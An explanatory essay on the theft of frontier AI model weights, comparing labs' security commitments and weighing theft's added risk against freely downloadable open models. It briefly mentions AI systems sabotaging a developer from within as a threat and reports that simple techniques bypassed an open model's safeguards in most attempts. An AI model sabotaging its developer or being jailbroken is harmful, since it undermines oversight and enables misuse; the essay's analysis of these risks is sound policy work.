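The reasons Google, Anthropic and OpenAI give for guarding against theft are mainly about what a thief would do with the model. Google's are the most detailed. In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, it recommends a minimum RAND security level for each of several dangerous abilities. The lowest is "2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

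Google recommends security level 2+ for models that could help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It says a leak could be highly damaging because some of these threats are hard to defend against, but that the people who would gain most are unlikely to be as capable of theft as RAND's third class of attacker, such as a crime syndicate. This is the mismatch described above, and it again leaves out a more capable thief who passes the model on.

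For models that greatly help with cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the weights. It still recommends 2+ because it thinks defenders could use AI too and society could adapt after a theft, so stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. This seems optimistic about how fast people adapt, given how many organisations had failed to install the Windows fix before WannaCry. Google also recommends 2+ for models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour. It expects that harm to develop more slowly and thinks social defences could work against it, though it calls its assessment exploratory.

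Google recommends higher security levels for models that can speed up AI research. It recommends level 3 once a model has helped speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, because a thief could use it to build still more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. It doesn't recommend a higher level at that point because it expects much of the speed-up to come from the systems around the model. It recommends level 4 for a model that can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. Someone with such a model and enough computing power might soon have abilities far beyond the other thresholds, and Google says this could be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence. It therefore considers level 4 security worthwhile even if it substantially hinders innovation.

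In version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic also recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 for models that automate AI research. This is meant to keep theft from making a catastrophe much more likely, even if the thieves are backed by leading states. Anthropic's policy differs from Google's mainly on biology. For models that help with known biological weapons, Anthropic asks only for precautions against opportunistic theft, but for models that help with new ones it recommends roughly SL4. Google has no separate threshold for new biological weapons. Anthropic's approach makes more sense, because a well-funded weapons team is a more plausible thief than a lone terrorist.

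In May 2025, Anthropic said that the dangers at its lower threshold for automating AI research mostly involved AI systems sabotaging the company from within and generally did not depend on theft. Its current recommendation, SL4, concerns more capable models, so it does not contradict that statement. Anthropic presents SL4 as advice to the whole industry and does not promise to reach it alone. It plans to fund ambitious research into protection against the best-resourced attackers. It adds that developers under credible common safety rules would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights.

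OpenAI says less about theft. It requires security controls for any model that reaches its "High" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A model reaches that level in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. Security is the only specific safeguard OpenAI requires for self-improvement at this level. OpenAI says this is because large investments in security and safety research must be well under way before models can fully automate AI research. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the company for not saying which attackers it plans to withstand. Outsiders need that information to judge whether the controls suit the threat.

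The April 2025 framework also required OpenAI to halt development of any model at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August 2026, as Astra approached that level in cybersecurity, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was revising the framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists stronger protection and encryption of weights among the measures OpenAI began introducing while developing Astra. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes weights, training data and customer data among the company's critical assets.

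Google believes its recommended security levels will have little social benefit unless all leading developers adopt them, because a thief can go to the least protected company with a comparable model. Companies may also be unable to protect themselves against states. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements to AI security. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI labs and could profit from some of the recommendations, though it has less obvious reason to favour this one.

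## How much theft adds when capable models are free to download

Anyone with suitable hardware can already download a capable model, strip out its refusals and run it unobserved. A theft therefore matters for its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that anyone who warns of a danger should first establish how serious it is without such models and how well existing defences work, then show what the models add. They found that the research so far was not good enough to establish the marginal risk. In their own analysis, they judged it low for cyberattacks but considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

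In the same year, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, studied whether the government should restrict open weights. According to Toh and Jain, it concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should prepare to monitor models and act as they improved. Both judgments are now out of date on hacking, because models have since learned to find and exploit software flaws without help. But the method still works, and for theft it means comparing the stolen model with the best one people can download.

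### The gap between open and closed models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate, using an index that tracks models' scores over time. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

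Other estimates are somewhat longer. In May, the research institute Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. In hacking, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The open model it rated highest was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Barry estimates a gap of six to seven months for its successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Open models may not always be further behind in hacking than overall, though. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's testing centre found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking and six overall.

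These estimates all compare open models with closed ones that the public can use or at least knows about. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Developers can also train their models to do well on public tests, which may make some open models look better than they are. A thief's advantage could therefore last longer than three to seven months.

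### The sceptics' case

If the published estimates are roughly right, anyone can download a model about as good as today's leading one within about half a year, so stealing the leading model mostly gives the thief earlier access. The thief has to break into a well-defended company and may be caught. A criminal gang that can wait a few months has little reason to try, so free models make theft less likely as well as less harmful.

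Free models are already good enough to do real damage. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most cybercriminals back. They would gain more from a private model that helps them a little with everything, and they can download one. Anthropic gives only people it approves access to its Mythos models.

Tests of GLM-5.3, which came out in August 2026, support this. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments on Firefox, a web browser with about 200 million users. Its maker, Mozilla, publishes the code of security fixes before the updates reach users. In that interval, GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack six recent versions, for about $1,000 of computing each. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers,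 reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, and has an interest in showing this contrast, but the finding also supports the sceptics, since an attacker with GLM-5.3 has little need to steal Claude.

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) concludes that stopping sophisticated users from misusing models is impractical, because they can turn to open ones, and that policy should therefore concentrate on limiting the damage. On this view, a government worried about AI-assisted hacking might do more good by paying people to fix old software than by helping AI companies guard their weights.

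### What a policy of secrecy would cost

Sceptics also worry that fear of leaked weights will lead governments to restrict open models despite their benefits. A hospital or law firm can run an open model without sending its data to anyone. The company that made the model cannot change or withdraw a downloaded copy, so researchers can repeat each other's experiments. Some safety research, including part of the UK AI Security Institute's work, needs access to the weights.

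Open models are also cheap. The institute paid about $85 for a long hacking test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimated that the test would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did less well. Low prices help people whom large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori. Farmers in East Africa use a small model that diagnoses cassava disease on a phone with no signal.

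The concentration of computing power makes this more important. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. For most other countries, adapting an existing model is the only realistic way to have their own. Gomes argues that restricting open weights without offering an alternative would push people towards unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation, where oversight is weaker. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. For example, Gomes points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips in 2024 and 2025, which shows that people evade controls but not that the controls made the world less safe.

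Much of the technology industry opposes restrictions on open weights. In July 2026, a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It had 32 signatories at first (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026) and 235 by early August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). They wrote that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because nobody can recall them, but that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They also warned that a few closed models could become single points of failure and "can be breached." Many signatories have money at stake. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models could raise chip sales for firms like Nvidia. Anthropic was the only major AI company that had not signed, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban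 them*. It has the opposite commercial interest because it sells access to closed models.

These are good arguments against banning open models, but they do not count against protecting closed ones. When a company restricts which employees can copy its weights, no hospital or farmer loses a model they would otherwise have had. The risk of a breach is also a reason for better security. That security mainly burdens the developer, whose research may slow down, and perhaps its customers, through higher prices.

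### A formula for the dispute

A simple formula shows where the two sides disagree:

added harm = p × h × m

Here p is the chance that someone steals the model, h is the extra harm the thief can do per month beyond what the best public model allows, and m is the number of months until a public model catches up. After that, theft adds no harm under the formula, even if total harm keeps rising, because anyone can then do what the thief did.

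Suppose p is 10% and h is 50 units of harm per month. These numbers and all those in the table are invented.

| Assumption about the extra harm | 6-month gap | 18-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 50 units a month | 30 | 90 |
| Starts at 50 and falls steadily to zero | 15 | 45 |
| Starts at 50 for the short gap and 150 for the long one, then falls steadily to zero | 15 | 135 |

The first row is the plain formula, in which a gap three times as long causes three times the harm. The second row accounts for public models improving each month, which gradually shrinks the thief's advantage until it disappears. The third also accounts for a model that is 18 months ahead being more capable than one that is six months ahead. The longer gap then causes nine times as much harm, so the length of the gap matters more than it does in the plain formula.

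Sceptics think a stolen model would stay ahead of free models for only a few months and add little harm in that time, because free models are already so capable. This argument is fairly convincing for ordinary cybercrime, but less so for a model that can do something no public model can, because the added harm could be very large until free models catch up.

A thief's advantage lasts from the theft until a comparable model is free to download. If that happens six months after the stolen model's release, somebody who steals it four months after release has a two-month advantage, while somebody who steals it two months before release has eight months. A thief therefore gains the most time by stealing a model early, when the fewest outsiders know it exists.

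The formula also fits misuse better than it fits the race between developers, because a state that uses a stolen model for six months of AI research keeps the results after public models catch up. Misuse can also cause harm beyond that point, since an intruder who used a stolen model to get into a power company's network may still be inside.

### What a few months can buy

The history of Mythos Preview suggests that a short gap can be valuable. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026 and gave it to selected defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. GLM-5.3 was released less than five months after the announcement.

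A thief who had stolen Mythos Preview in April could have searched for the same flaws at the same time as the defenders. The defenders would have lost much of their head start, and the danger would have been greatest in the first weeks, when almost nothing had been fixed. Averaging over the months of the gap therefore understates the harm an early theft could do. The UK AI Security Institute also sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

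It is hard to say how much harm this would have done. Some of the 10,000 flaws were probably still unfixed when GLM-5.3 came out. A thief might have used the model sparingly to keep the theft secret. And GLM-5.3 may not be quite as good as Mythos Preview. If Barry's six to seven months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, it matches closed models from before Mythos Preview, and the defenders' advantage lasted longer than Anthropic suggests.

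The signatories of the open letter could reply that Project Glasswing helped only the organisations Anthropic chose, while everyone else had to wait. That is a fair complaint about access, but Anthropic could have addressed it by inviting more defenders, and a theft would not have helped any of them.

### Testing before release

A developer can test how dangerous a model might become before publishing it, as OpenAI did before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It then compared the altered models with other open models and with o3, one of its closed models.

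Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Compared with other open models, it may have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not advance much beyond them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. They are fairly reassuring even though OpenAI did the study itself, because it had the staff and computing power to make a more serious attempt than most attackers could.

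OpenAI's study in effect measured marginal risk, and it reassured the company partly because comparable open models already existed. One weakness of this approach is that, if every developer reasons this way, each can publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last. After ten such releases, the public has a much more dangerous model, even though no company judged its own release to be a large step.

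Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also considered GLM-5.3 so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for testing and stronger controls. It gave selected security partners early access. The later results from Fasano and colleagues suggest that these precautions achieved little. Still, Z.ai could have waited longer or withheld the weights altogether, a choice a developer no longer has once its model is stolen.

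### Models nobody planned to release

No public equivalent is on the way for some of the models a thief could take. OpenAI published the original gpt-oss models but not the versions it had trained to be dangerous. Other companies may keep altered models for testing, and experimental models they later decide are unsafe to sell. For these models, the usual gap of three to seven months is a poor guide to how soon the public would get something similar.

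The gap can also differ between abilities. If the developers of open models leave dangerous biology out of their training data, a public model might match a stolen one in coding within months but take years to match its knowledge of pathogens. A general index would then show that the gap had closed even though public models still lagged in knowledge of pathogens, the most worrying part of the gap.

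Open models might also fail to keep up with closed ones. Their developers might hold back their best work, as Z.ai briefly did, or governments might stop them from publishing it. Better defences against distillation could slow developers who train their models on the outputs of closed ones. AI that speeds up research could also widen the gap, since the companies with the best models would benefit first. Any of these would make stolen weights more valuable, so the sceptics' case depends on open models keeping up.

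### Supporting both open release and strong security

It is consistent to support both open release and strong weight security, as several companies do. OpenAI signed the open letter and published gpt-oss but keeps its best models closed, and Google publishes its Gemma models but guards Gemini. A company can reasonably publish models that add little to what people already have and protect those that add a lot. Toh and Jain similarly consider open weights appropriate for models meant for education, but want the most capable ones available only to identified users. Brookings also argues that open and closed models have complementary roles.

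If a company says the theft of its model would put biological weapons within reach of terrorists, it cannot consistently publish an equally capable model a month later. Similarly, people who want developers to publish their most capable models straight away have little reason to fear that theft will spread dangerous abilities, since publication would spread them further.

They could still object to theft because of who benefits. Defenders, auditors and rival companies all get a model that its developer publishes, while only the state gets one that it steals and keeps secret. Theft could therefore be worse than publication for the balance of power, even though publication makes misuse by terrorists more likely, since they would be unlikely to get a copy that a state kept to itself.

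Gomes, who opposes simply restricting open weights, also proposes making theft harder by having the most capable models run only on chips that can verify that a copy is authorised. This should prevent people from running unauthorised copies. Replacing existing chips would take years, and a state with enough older hardware could ignore the rule.

Rescorla wants trusted developers to offer both open and closed models, because a model from an untrusted developer may behave maliciously even on the user's own machine. That gives Americans who distrust Chinese developers a reason to want better American open models, which would need about three months' worth of progress to match Kimi. If American open models overtook Kimi, the gap between open and closed models would narrow, and stolen weights would be worth less, but only because attackers could download more capable models for free.
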